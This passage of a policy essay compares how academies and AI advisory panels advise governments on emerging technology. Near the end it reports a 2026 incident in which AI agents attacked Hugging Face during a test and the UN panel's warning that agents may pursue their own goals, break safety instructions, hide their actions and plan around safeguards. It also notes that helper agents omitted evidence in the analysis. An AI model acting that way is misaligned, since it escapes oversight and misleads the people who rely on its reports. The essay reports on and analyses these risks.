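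The effects on the economy are much less advanced. The committee cited estimates that AI might raise productivity growth from about 1.4% a year to 3% in the coming decade. (The summary mistakenly gives these figures for GDP growth, but the concluding chapter has them right.) In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

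In medicine, the committee expected AI to advise doctors, who would still make the final decision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, and supervision then loosens in stages. The pilot shows how AI could go from assisting doctors to replacing them, although a single pilot for a minor condition does not prove the committee wrong.

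### Asking twice for better tracking

Both committees gave similar advice on how to fill the gaps in their knowledge. In 2017 the National Academies recommended a sustained research programme on technology and work. They suggested an AI progress index to track abilities such as image recognition, conversation, medical diagnosis and legal advice, and a panel of technical experts to make regular forecasts. In 2024 they called for tracking AI's progress, adoption and effects on workers in "near real time".

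This advice suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write reports about it, because a committee can recommend what a government should measure even if it cannot predict what AI will do in three years. The 2017 list included conversation and legal advice, so an index built from it might have shown officials how quickly language models were improving before ChatGPT made this obvious.

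Some of this tracking now exists, but the academies' part in it is hard to establish. The National Science Foundation announced a research theme on work and technology in 2016. The 2017 committee fitted its proposals under that existing theme, so the theme is not evidence that the foundation acted on them. Later in 2017, Stanford University began publishing an annual AI Index, with Brynjolfsson on its steering committee. The index came out of an existing Stanford project and does some of what the 2017 committee wanted, but it is not a government programme.

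After the first report, the Census Bureau created a business survey that included questions about AI adoption. In September 2023 it also started asking companies about AI every two weeks, fourteen months before the second committee published its call for frequent data. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work, and told statistical agencies to study the subject with data they already had. This is close to what the committee wanted, but economists and legislators had been asking for the same thing.

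The 2024 report's uptake is hard to measure because the report officially makes no recommendations. Kearney's article on the academies' AI work does not credit it with any law or budget. Even if Congress funds a new data partnership, the academies could show only that a committee mentioned the idea, not that it advised Congress to adopt it.

### The life sciences report loses its patron

The academies' other large AI study of this period was quicker. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, told the defence secretary to commission a study from the academies, with recommendations, on how AI might increase or reduce biological risks. The academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, less than seventeen months after the order.

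By then President Trump had revoked the order, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The committee finished its work anyway, but it delivered its advice to an administration that had rejected the policy behind the request. The interval between request and report was short by academy standards, but it included a presidential election. A study that Congress requires by law is less exposed to a change of administration, although the workforce study shows that a statute does not guarantee a prompt answer.

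The life sciences committee judged that AI tools could help to design relatively simple biological molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, largely because suitable training data did not exist. Within six months, in September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. They had used a well-known virus as a template, and viruses that infect bacteria do not infect people, so the result weakened the committee's judgment without overturning it.

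The committee had prepared for this better than the workforce committee had prepared for progress in reasoning. The workforce committee found that language models reason badly, but didn't say what developments would show that this had changed. This committee recommended an "if-then" approach, in which the government watches for particular developments, such as new kinds of biological data, and reassesses the risk when they occur. Because the committee had explained what its judgment depended on, readers could tell when to stop relying on it.

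The 2025 AI Action Plan also called for testing advanced AI models for biological risks. This overlaps with the committee's advice on monitoring, but AI companies and the previous administration had wanted such tests before the committee reported.

### The Royal Society on machine learning and on science

The Royal Society published *Machine learning* in April 2017, the same month as the first American workforce report. Machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, is the method behind nearly all modern AI. The Society's working group thought machine learning's uses were too varied for a single set of rules and preferred to leave most governance to the bodies that already oversaw sectors such as health and transport.

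The American committee similarly wrote in 2024 that most regulation would probably apply to individual uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, though it allowed that governments might also regulate language models in general. Governments usually regulate a general technology by its uses, and plenty of AI law still works that way. But the most capable models can write software, give medical advice and search for security flaws, so no single sector's regulator is responsible for them. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes laws in New York, California and Illinois that regulate the developers of such models directly. The Society's approach suited the specialised systems of 2017 but is now partly out of date.

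British policy did move in a direction the Society favoured. In June 2017 the Society and the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, jointly proposed a national body to oversee how organisations use data. That November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in its budget. The proposal may not have prompted this decision, because the Conservative Party had already promised a commission on data use and ethics in its May election manifesto. The centre was an advisory body inside government with no regulatory powers, and in 2024 ministers renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

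The Society returned to AI in May 2024 with *Science in the age of AI*, a report on how researchers use the technology. It warned that scientists might come to depend on commercial systems they could not inspect, which would make results hard to reproduce. It also called for universities to have better access to computing power. The American committee was also concerned about access, and noted that a leading language model cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which universities typically could not afford.

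The worry about access looks well founded, because few university departments could run 10,000 agents on one problem. Reproducibility has turned out to depend on the subject. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line even if nobody knows how the AI found it, so mathematicians can accept a result from a secret model. Biologists and social scientists have no comparable way to check a finding. Britain has since expanded public computing for AI research, but the government had already announced a national AI research resource in 2023, before the Society reported.

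## Why reports are slow, and what separates those that are used from those that are ignored

The study of AI and work took almost four years and has not led to any binding rule. When rules did follow a report, governments took two to nine times as long to adopt them as the academies had taken to write the report, so slow committees are not usually the main cause of delay.

The table gives both intervals, in months, for the main reports on the five technologies. An asterisk means the first interval starts when the committee began work and leaves out any earlier negotiations.

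| Report | Request to report | Report to first binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | about 12 | 23 |
| Field tests of engineered organisms, 1989 | about 10 | none |
| Nanotechnology, 2004 | 13 | 64 |
| Geoengineering (Royal Society), 2009 | about 12* | none |
| Gene drives, 2016 | 11* | 94 |
| Sunlight reflection, 2021 | about 28* | none |
| AI and work, 2024 | 47 | none so far |
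| AI in the life sciences, 2025 | under 17 | none so far |

The three reports that led to rules each took about a year, but so did two that led to none. Faster committees would also have done little to speed up the rules on nanotechnology and gene drives, which came 77 and 105 months after the reports were requested. If both committees had worked twice as fast and the regulators had taken as long as they did, the rules would have come only about six months sooner.

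The time a committee takes matters more for AI, because two extra years can make an account of language models obsolete.

### Where the months go

The committee studying AI and work held its first session with outside experts eighteen months after the Act that ordered the study. It spent roughly the next year hearing evidence and writing its account of the leading models, which stops in July 2023. Further drafting, review and production took the remaining sixteen months. This division is approximate, since some of the employment figures date from 2024, but the committee seems to have gathered most of what it knew about AI in only about a quarter of the 47 months.

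Review is slow partly because somebody has to check every revision. In November 2026 the National Academies postponed a report on correcting the scientific record because some citations gave the wrong first names for authors. Their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that staff had added references in response to peer review, after the main citation check, and nobody had verified them. The references were to real publications, and the delay was only five days.

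For gene drives, most of the delay came after the report was published. NIH waited 42 months before consulting its advisers. The advisers took 21 months to report, and NIH took another 23 to propose changes to its Guidelines and 8 more to finish them. By contrast, NIH had appointed its recombinant DNA committee ten weeks after the 1974 letter. Biologists had stopped certain experiments then and needed rules before they could resume. Gene drive research could continue under the existing rules, so few people had a reason to hurry NIH.

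### The National Science Foundation's evaluation

The National Science Foundation has paid for many academy projects, and its staff tried to find out what made some more useful than others. They described the results in *Impact Assessments of NSF Awards to the National Academies*, written in 2018 or later.

They first counted how many copies of each report were distributed, how much attention it received online, and how often the foundation's calls for proposals and the White House and Congress websites mentioned it. They considered these measures crude, but found that more expensive projects did not score better on them. For example, seven congressional documents mentioned the report from a $200,000 workshop on successful science teaching in schools.

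They then asked the foundation's research directorates which academy awards had the most and least impact, and why. The directorates judged 20 consensus studies high-impact and 8 low-impact, and were uncertain about 3. The high-impact studies lasted 22 months and cost $475,733 on average. The low-impact ones lasted 30 months and cost $543,221, about 14% more.

Staff most often explained an award's impact by whether its recommendations were new or insightful. They mentioned such recommendations for 24 high-impact awards of all kinds, and typically the lack of them for 8 low-impact ones. Timing came up for 12 high-impact awards and 4 low-impact ones. Staff mentioned a clear charge to the committee for only 3 high-impact awards but 6 low-impact ones, which suggests that a vague charge is more likely to hurt a study than a clear one is to help it. The evaluators also warned that even timely recommendations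 could be too general to have much effect.

The eight-month difference is easy to overinterpret. The figures measure the length of the foundation's awards, which exclude the negotiations beforehand and may not end when the report appears. Eight studies are also very few. If one had lasted five years, the other seven would have averaged less than 26 months. Delay may also be a symptom of other problems, since a committee with an unclear charge is likely to take longer and write a less useful report.

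The directorates chose examples of success and failure, so the ratio of 20 to 8 is not a success rate. They also judged projects that their own organisation had paid for, and they did not always agree. One programme director thought a cybersecurity study was highly successful because people around the world had downloaded it and it had inspired further studies, but another strongly disagreed.

Staff may also have given some reports too much credit. They praised the timing of the 2017 report on information technology and the workforce and called it a key input to the foundation's research theme on the future of work. But the theme was older than the report, so the report can at most have influenced the grants that followed.

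The evaluation is least helpful on regulation, because most of the successes it describes are changes to research programmes. One report on the earth sciences, for example, led the foundation to set up observatories for the zone between bedrock and the treetops. A research funder can adopt such advice in its next call for proposals, but a regulator needs legal authority and enough evidence to defend a rule. Regulators may even be less likely to use advice that is new. The 1989 report on field tests, which the White House used readily, supported an approach the government had already chosen.

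The evaluators wanted the academies to develop studies that take six months to a year and to reserve multi-year studies for subjects of lasting interest. They also wanted the foundation to process urgent proposals faster and to rarely extend a project when the delay would severely limit its impact. The same foundation sponsored the long-overdue study of AI and work.

### Counting mentions in Congress

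The conference paper *Institutional Determinants of the Usage of Scientific and Technical Information in Policymaking* (Kao, Youtie and colleagues, 2015) is a larger study, covering 589 National Research Council reports from 2005 to 2012. The researchers checked whether the academies had briefed Congress on each report and whether congressional documents referred to it. The findings of more than half the reports did not reach Congress.

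That figure is hard to interpret. Many academy reports are meant for an agency and can succeed without any legislator hearing of them. Some of the reports that did reach Congress probably changed nothing, since a briefing or a mention is far weaker evidence of influence than a law.

Two of the other results are awkward for the academies. Reports that relied more on scientific and technical information were less likely to reach Congress. Reports by committees with diverse expertise, which the academies deliberately seek, were less likely to affect policy than those by more uniform committees. These are correlations, and diverse committees may get the broader and more contested questions. But the results suggest that the features that make a report trustworthy can also make it harder for legislators to use.

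The National Academies keep a record of laws that mention them on their *Office of Congressional and Government Affairs* page, which has 50 items, mostly legislation since 2015. The list includes both laws that order new studies and laws that refer to earlier findings, so it is better evidence of continuing demand for academy advice than of its use.

Research on scientific citations suggests that it is difficult to persuade both parties. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers* describes an analysis of congressional reports, hearings and think tank publications, in which Democrats and Republicans usually cited different research, even on the same topic. The few papers that both parties cited were exceptionally influential among scientists, and policy documents that cited them were themselves cited more often. The analysis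 was not specifically about academy reports, but it supports the idea that evidence both sides accept is valuable and hard to produce.

None of these studies counts binding rules. For those, the individual cases are still the best evidence.

### Who was able to act

The three reports that led to binding rules each reached a body that could already act on them. NIH changed its grant conditions for both recombinant DNA and gene drives, and the European Union was already rewriting its cosmetics law. The 2021 geoengineering committee's recommendations depended on Congress creating and funding a new programme. The committee on AI and work made no formal recommendations.

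This agrees with the foundation's advice that committees should recommend actions achievable in the circumstances. Its evaluators pointed out that a request for more money is useless once it is too late to increase a budget.

But governments that can act on a report's advice may still choose not to. The British government could have paid for research on the toxicity of nanoparticles, as its academies asked, but chose to spend far more on commercial development. Governments most readily adopt advice they already agree with, as the White House did in 1992. A committee could therefore get more of its recommendations adopted by proposing only what officials already plan to do, but its advice would then make very little difference. This makes adoption a poor measure of a report's quality unless the report changed what the government would otherwise have done.

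### A consultation with three authors

Academies can advise more quickly by leaving out parts of the usual process. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, released on 24 June 2026, is a rapid expert consultation. Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna wrote it and are responsible for its content. A private family fund paid for it, so there was no federal sponsor to negotiate with.

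The statement of task covered steps that governments and companies might take in response to AI, but excluded "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice". The authors partly got round this by writing that organisations will need stronger security practices and better software, and that defenders will need new incentives. Readers can easily tell what the authors favour, but officials cannot cite those preferences as recommendations of the National Academies, which are often what officials want from an academy.

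The National Academies' executive summary makes a clear and specific case that AI is likely to help attackers first, because it can shorten the work of finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and deceiving people. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and maintain complicated systems, all of which are harder to speed up. According to the summary, restricting access to the best models or exports of critical hardware might give defenders more time, but this is unlikely to last because models that anyone can download will spread the same abilities. The summary therefore puts more emphasis on making systems resilient.

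They also warned that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend computers. This makes it hard for officials to know how much danger they face or when it has changed.

Events so far are consistent with the argument about attackers. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). It describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords. The attack took place in February, before the consultation appeared, so the consultation described the danger accurately but did not predict it.

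There is little sign yet that the consultation influenced the government. When Kearney listed it among the academies' AI work in September, he mentioned no resulting action. Five months is too short to expect a regulation, but the consultation gave officials no recommendation to adopt. Congress has also now received the GAO's assessment of the same subject.

The academies' account of the project gives no start date, so it is unclear how fast the consultation was. The consultation did avoid the need for 10 to 20 people to agree on a text, but as a result it lacked the authority that such an agreement gives.

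### Six weeks on greenhouse gases

The academies' 2025 study of greenhouse gases is a better test of whether faster reports have more influence, because it was still a consensus report and had a fixed deadline. On 1 August 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. The public had until 22 September to comment.

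*National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025) announced the study on 7 August. The National Academies (2025) published the report 41 days later, on 17 September, five days before comments closed. In those 41 days, a committee of 16 considered more than 200 public submissions. Its 135-page report concluded that EPA's original finding was accurate and that the evidence of harm was now stronger and "beyond scientific dispute".

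The committee could work this quickly partly because the academy paid for the study from its endowment and did not have to negotiate with a sponsor. The question was also unusually easy to answer in six weeks, because the members were reviewing what scientists had learned since 2009 in a field with an enormous published literature and many earlier assessments. A committee on a new technology could be funded the same way, but it would not have decades of evidence to summarise.

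Another academy study in climate science took much longer. It covered attribution, which means estimating how far climate change has influenced individual weather events. The committee first met in November 2024 and reported in July 2026, about 20 months later. This study had private outside sponsors and a less established subject, so procedure cannot explain the whole difference.

The greenhouse gas report reached EPA in time because it was done quickly. A six-month study, the shortest the academies usually promise, would have appeared only days before EPA announced its final rule on 12 February 2026. According to the National Academies' slides about the study, the Clean Air Act also requires EPA to consider the academy's input. EPA still withdrew the finding, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *What They Are Saying* (2026) called this the "single largest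 deregulatory action in U.S. history".

EPA did change its reasons. In August 2025 it had supported its proposal with a Department of Energy report by five scientists who thought others were overstating the dangers of climate change. The final rule left out the citations to that report, according to *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026). EPA instead argued that the Clean Air Act did not authorise it to set emission standards in response to global climate change. It said that under this interpretation "we cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies in this regulatory context".

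The academies probably contributed to this retreat. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* describes their report as the most powerful scientific critique EPA received. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that EPA dropped its scientific case because it would have been vulnerable in court. It points to the strong opposition from scientists and to a federal court's decision that the administration had broken the law when it formed the group behind the Energy Department's report. Nobody outside EPA can say how much each factor mattered.

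Some critics doubt that EPA abandoned the scientific argument. *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, contends that several of EPA's supposedly legal arguments still depend on disputing basic climate science. If so, the report had even less effect than the change in wording suggests.

The report failed if judged by uptake, since the rule that followed was the opposite of what its conclusions supported. It may still have made one justification for that rule harder to use, but this effect is limited because a government that loses an argument about evidence can sometimes reach the same decision on legal grounds.

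The academies faced a political backlash for acting without a request. Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called the self-funded study a departure from their usual practice of responding to agencies or Congress. Mervis (2025), in *House panels charge U.S. National Academies with producing partisan studies*, reported that the House oversight committee questioned their impartiality and that the appropriations committee included a warning in a spending bill. Self-funding ruled out the charge that a sponsor had bought the findings, but opponents could still accuse the academies of choosing to enter a political fight.

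### Depending on sponsors

The academies could hardly pay for all their studies from their endowment. In 2025 the National Research Council, their operating arm, spent $189 million. NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department are the main funders of the work it does itself.

The Council's finances were weak even before the second Trump administration took office. *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025) reported deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. In 2025 the Council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000.

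Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports from the academy's accounts that the Council's total spending fell by 8% that year, while spending on its direct work, which includes staff pay and committee meetings, fell by 14%. The Council spent 27% less money from the National Science Foundation and 20% less from NASA, but 10% more from the Energy Department. An academy spokesperson cautioned that spending in one year can come from earlier awards, so these figures do not measure the cancelled contracts. The academy as a whole finished the year with a surplus of $3.6 million after raising membership dues, receiving more donations and cutting costs.

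In June 2025 the National Academies (2025) announced that they would merge most of the work of five programme divisions into two centres, one for health, people and places and the other for science and technology. They had been planning the change for a year and said it would make them more timely, flexible and financially sustainable. *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm* (Mervis, 2025) reported that up to a fifth of the advisory boards might be eliminated. The boards can propose subjects that no agency has thought to ask about, so losing them could make the academies more dependent on requests.

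It is too early to know whether the new structure will produce faster reports. Fewer divisions might reduce internal delays, but a smaller staff could easily cancel that gain. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that staff shortages and other cutbacks had affected even work funded largely by private donors.

The pressure became more direct in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*, reported that on 19 July Trump told officials to consider suspending or debarring the academies, which would cut them off from federal funding. He was complaining about a climate chapter in a reference manual for judges that the academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. The center had removed the chapter from its online version in February, after 27 Republican state attorneys general objected.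 Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, had refused to remove it from the academies' version.

The academy took the chapter down after the president's threat. According to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*, the academy said that questions about how the chapter was developed warranted an independent review. The chapter's authors had already told critics that scientists and judges had reviewed it extensively, to the same standard as every other chapter.

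The chapter was not a consensus report, and the academy may have had good reasons to examine the process. It had also published the attribution report in July despite demands from House Republicans for confidential information about the committee. But the timing of the withdrawal makes it harder to believe that funders cannot affect what the academies publish. The rules described earlier keep a sponsor out of a committee's deliberations, but they offer no protection when the government threatens the whole institution's funding.

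By August the academies had hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026) reported that the debarment dispute was still unresolved at the end of September.

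## What the record implies for advice on frontier AI

Governments no longer depend on the National Academies alone for advice on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023, governments have set up several new advisory bodies. Three are standing panels, which continue between reports. A fourth, a working group in California, wrote a single report, and a state law reflecting it followed just over three months later. All four depart from academy procedure, so they provide some evidence on whether a different procedure would suit AI better.

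### Four new advisory bodies

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit asked for a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the result, the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. The governments that will use the report therefore help produce it but cannot veto what it says.

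The first edition appeared in January 2025, about 14 months after the summit, which is a normal pace for an academy report. By that autumn, the chair and lead writers had concluded that a yearly report was too slow, and *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) introduced the first of two shorter updates. The first update came out on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025), and the second, on safeguards, came out on 25 November (*Second key update*, 2025). The second update had two lead writers and eleven others (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), about as many people as sit on an academy committee. The second full edition followed ten weeks later, on 3 February 2026.

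The 2026 International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so nobody can measure its uptake in the strict sense. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) promised that the findings would inform a summit in India that month. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records a discussion there between Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. These sources show that the report received attention, which is much weaker evidence of influence than a law would be.

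The United Nations took longer to start. In September 2024 a group of UN experts called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They first met in person in April 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the international conference it was meant to inform.

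The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement in a "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" way. It doesn't cover military AI. Governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, but the UN does not review or approve the AI panel's findings.

The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. On its *Preliminary Report* web page, the panel also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful, which is almost exactly Collingridge's dilemma. Secretary-General António Guterres, who can give advice that the panel cannot, told governments "do not wait", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). So far the report has led to no binding rule.

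California's group began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the largest AI models, and asked experts to help the state "develop workable guardrails", according to the California Senate. In his veto message, quoted in an early bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom objected to rules that were not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Critics can reasonably suspect what Weiss called symbolic use when a governor vetoes a bill and commissions a study instead, but this study did lead to a law.

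The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors. Ten of the 13 people in the writing and editing group were at Stanford, a concentration that an academy would probably have avoided. However, the California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's draft on 18 March and invited comments from anyone interested, which academy committees do not do. The final version came out on 17 June, nine months after the veto.

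Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, 104 days after the final report. The bill's link to the report is unusually well documented. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Wiener also connected the two in a statement released by the California Governor's Office.

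The law's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

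Some of this had other origins. Wiener had wanted a law before the working group existed, and the California Senate describes SB 53 as codifying commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. The group probably contributed most by giving the governor and the legislature a version they could both accept. Legislators then weakened the bill to reduce opposition, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

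The European Union's scientific panel has the more practical job of helping officials enforce the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's rules in March 2025 and invited applications that June in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), almost 15 months after setting the rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least 80% must come from the EU and its close partners, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

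Unlike the other bodies, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions a special meeting in October but no alert.

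| Body | People | Time to first report | Recommends policy | Officials must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US academy committee | Usually 10–20 members | Usually 6–24 months, plus negotiations | Usually | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 contributors | About 14 months | No | No |
| UN panel | 40 members | 10 months | No | No |
| California working group | 23 authors | 9 months | Yes | No |
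| EU panel | 60 members | Not applicable | Advises on enforcement | Yes, to a qualified alert |

### The UN panel's first fast response

In July 2026, during the cybersecurity test described earlier, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN panel released a brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September. Researchers had long warned that people might lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. The panel found that all three conditions had occurred together in a real system, according to its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

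The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, better cybersecurity would help for a while, but a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. It also reviewed methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and thought they might not be enough for more capable agents.

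The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the incident. The second needs support from other research, because one break-in during a test cannot establish what training methods generally do. The panel did consider the incident alongside wider research, but its claim that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling" is a strong one for a press release.

Two months is fast for a panel of 40 people from every region. An academy would probably still have been negotiating the statement of task at that point. The panel could begin without anyone's permission because it already had members, co-chairs and a mandate to write about emerging issues. It also saved some time by releasing an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

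Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had investigated before the panel did and published their account in August. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how they reviewed 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The AI agents they used to help with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. The researchers reached some of their major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. A panel that published in July, using what was public then, would have missed important facts, so how soon anyone could give good advice depended partly on when OpenAI shared its data.

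At the discussion in India five months before the July incident, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a key emerging risk was autonomous agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. His warning was specific, and it describes the incident rather well.

No rule yet appears to reflect the brief. The EU panel held its special meeting on 9 October, less than three weeks after the brief, to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models. Bengio is a member of that panel too. But the incidents were reason enough to meet, so the timing is only weak evidence that the brief had any influence.

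### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

The biologists who wrote the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA included the inventors of the method and knew as much about it as anybody. With frontier AI, much of the evidence belongs to companies. They know how they trained a model, how they monitor it and what their unreleased models can do. Outsiders can test a released product, but that tells them little about what the company did in the months before release. The 1976 Guidelines got their force from grant conditions, which give little leverage over these companies.

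Advisers' ties to industry are harder to avoid than they were in biology in 1974. The EU excludes from its expert panel anyone who works for a provider of general-purpose AI or has a contract with one, and it publishes members' declarations of interest. This rule is clearer than the American academies' case-by-case waivers, but it covers only current ties. The panel includes Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Such a panel would be hard to staff without some former employees, who are among the few outsiders who know how these companies work.

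The technology also changes while people are writing about it. The AI company Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models as of 15 July. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a gap of about a month already felt long. METR published its most detailed reviews on 5 November, almost four months after the assessment date.

### A standing panel or a single committee

AI's pace is the best argument for a standing panel. The academies' account of AI and work still describes the leading models of July 2023. A standing panel can publish a correction without finding a new sponsor or recruiting new members. Academies rarely produce the kind of publication that governing AI requires, such as the UN brief and the International AI Safety Report's two updates in 2025.

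The trouble with permanent panels is that the same people keep giving the advice. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Maksym Andriushchenko, who co-wrote the second update, is also on the EU panel. When the three bodies agree, a minister may think that three independent groups have reached the same conclusion. Collingridge's example of the authority on lead whose mistake shaped the safe limit illustrates this danger. Fixed terms would help, but the EU panel's terms are renewable, and fixed terms don't stop the same person from sitting on several panels.

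Standing panels can also be slow to set up, as the EU's was. The fastest law came from a group that wrote one report, on a question that the governor and the legislature had to settle within about a year. A standing panel has no such deadline and can easily keep describing a problem indefinitely.

A government probably needs both a standing panel to keep the facts up to date and a temporary group to use them when there is a bill to write. The law itself can then provide for revision. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and its developers still fit. This matters because better methods might soon produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the department can only recommend changes, since legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered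 developer by regulation.

### Description or recommendation

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel describe the evidence and leave policy to governments. The California group made recommendations, and it is the only one of the four whose work has led to a law. According to CalMatters, even its draft urged legislators to make companies disclose more about how they build and operate their models. Legislators can write that kind of advice into a bill much more easily than they can act on a finding that safeguards are falling behind.

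In earlier reports, specific recommendations were easier to track. Congress clearly ignored those of the 2021 geoengineering committee, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone has acted on the "opportunities" in the academies' study of AI and work.

International bodies have good reason not to recommend policies. Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still support a shared account of what it does, and some would probably leave a panel that told them what laws to pass. Choosing a policy also requires judgments about fairness, risk and economic growth, on which scientists have no special authority. Jasanoff and Hurlbut would be unlikely to support 40 experts making those judgments for the world.

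This is a strong reason for the UN panel not to recommend a particular law, but a weaker reason to avoid options altogether. The panel could set out three ways of controlling AI agents, estimate what each would cost and prevent, and leave the choice to governments. It could also identify the developments that should make a government reconsider, as the academies' committee on AI and biology did. The EU's qualified alert is more forceful because officials have to make a decision in response, even though the panel issuing it does not have to say what the policy should be.

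National advisers have less excuse for only describing the issues. If a legislature asks for recommendations, as Congress did when it ordered the study of AI and jobs, the advisers should make them.

### Agreement or recorded disagreement

Academy committees aim for unanimity, which can hide the disagreements about AI that officials most need to know about. The academies' committee on AI and work thought it unlikely that AI would soon outcompete people at nearly everything. Some members may have expected this within five years and others never, but a legislator could not tell from the agreed wording.

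The UN panel's mandate to document disagreements is therefore an improvement, at least in principle. METR's work for Anthropic shows how useful a precise disagreement can be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that the company used as an early warning. An official who reads this learns that both parties consider the immediate danger small, and that it may be time to prepare for a larger one.

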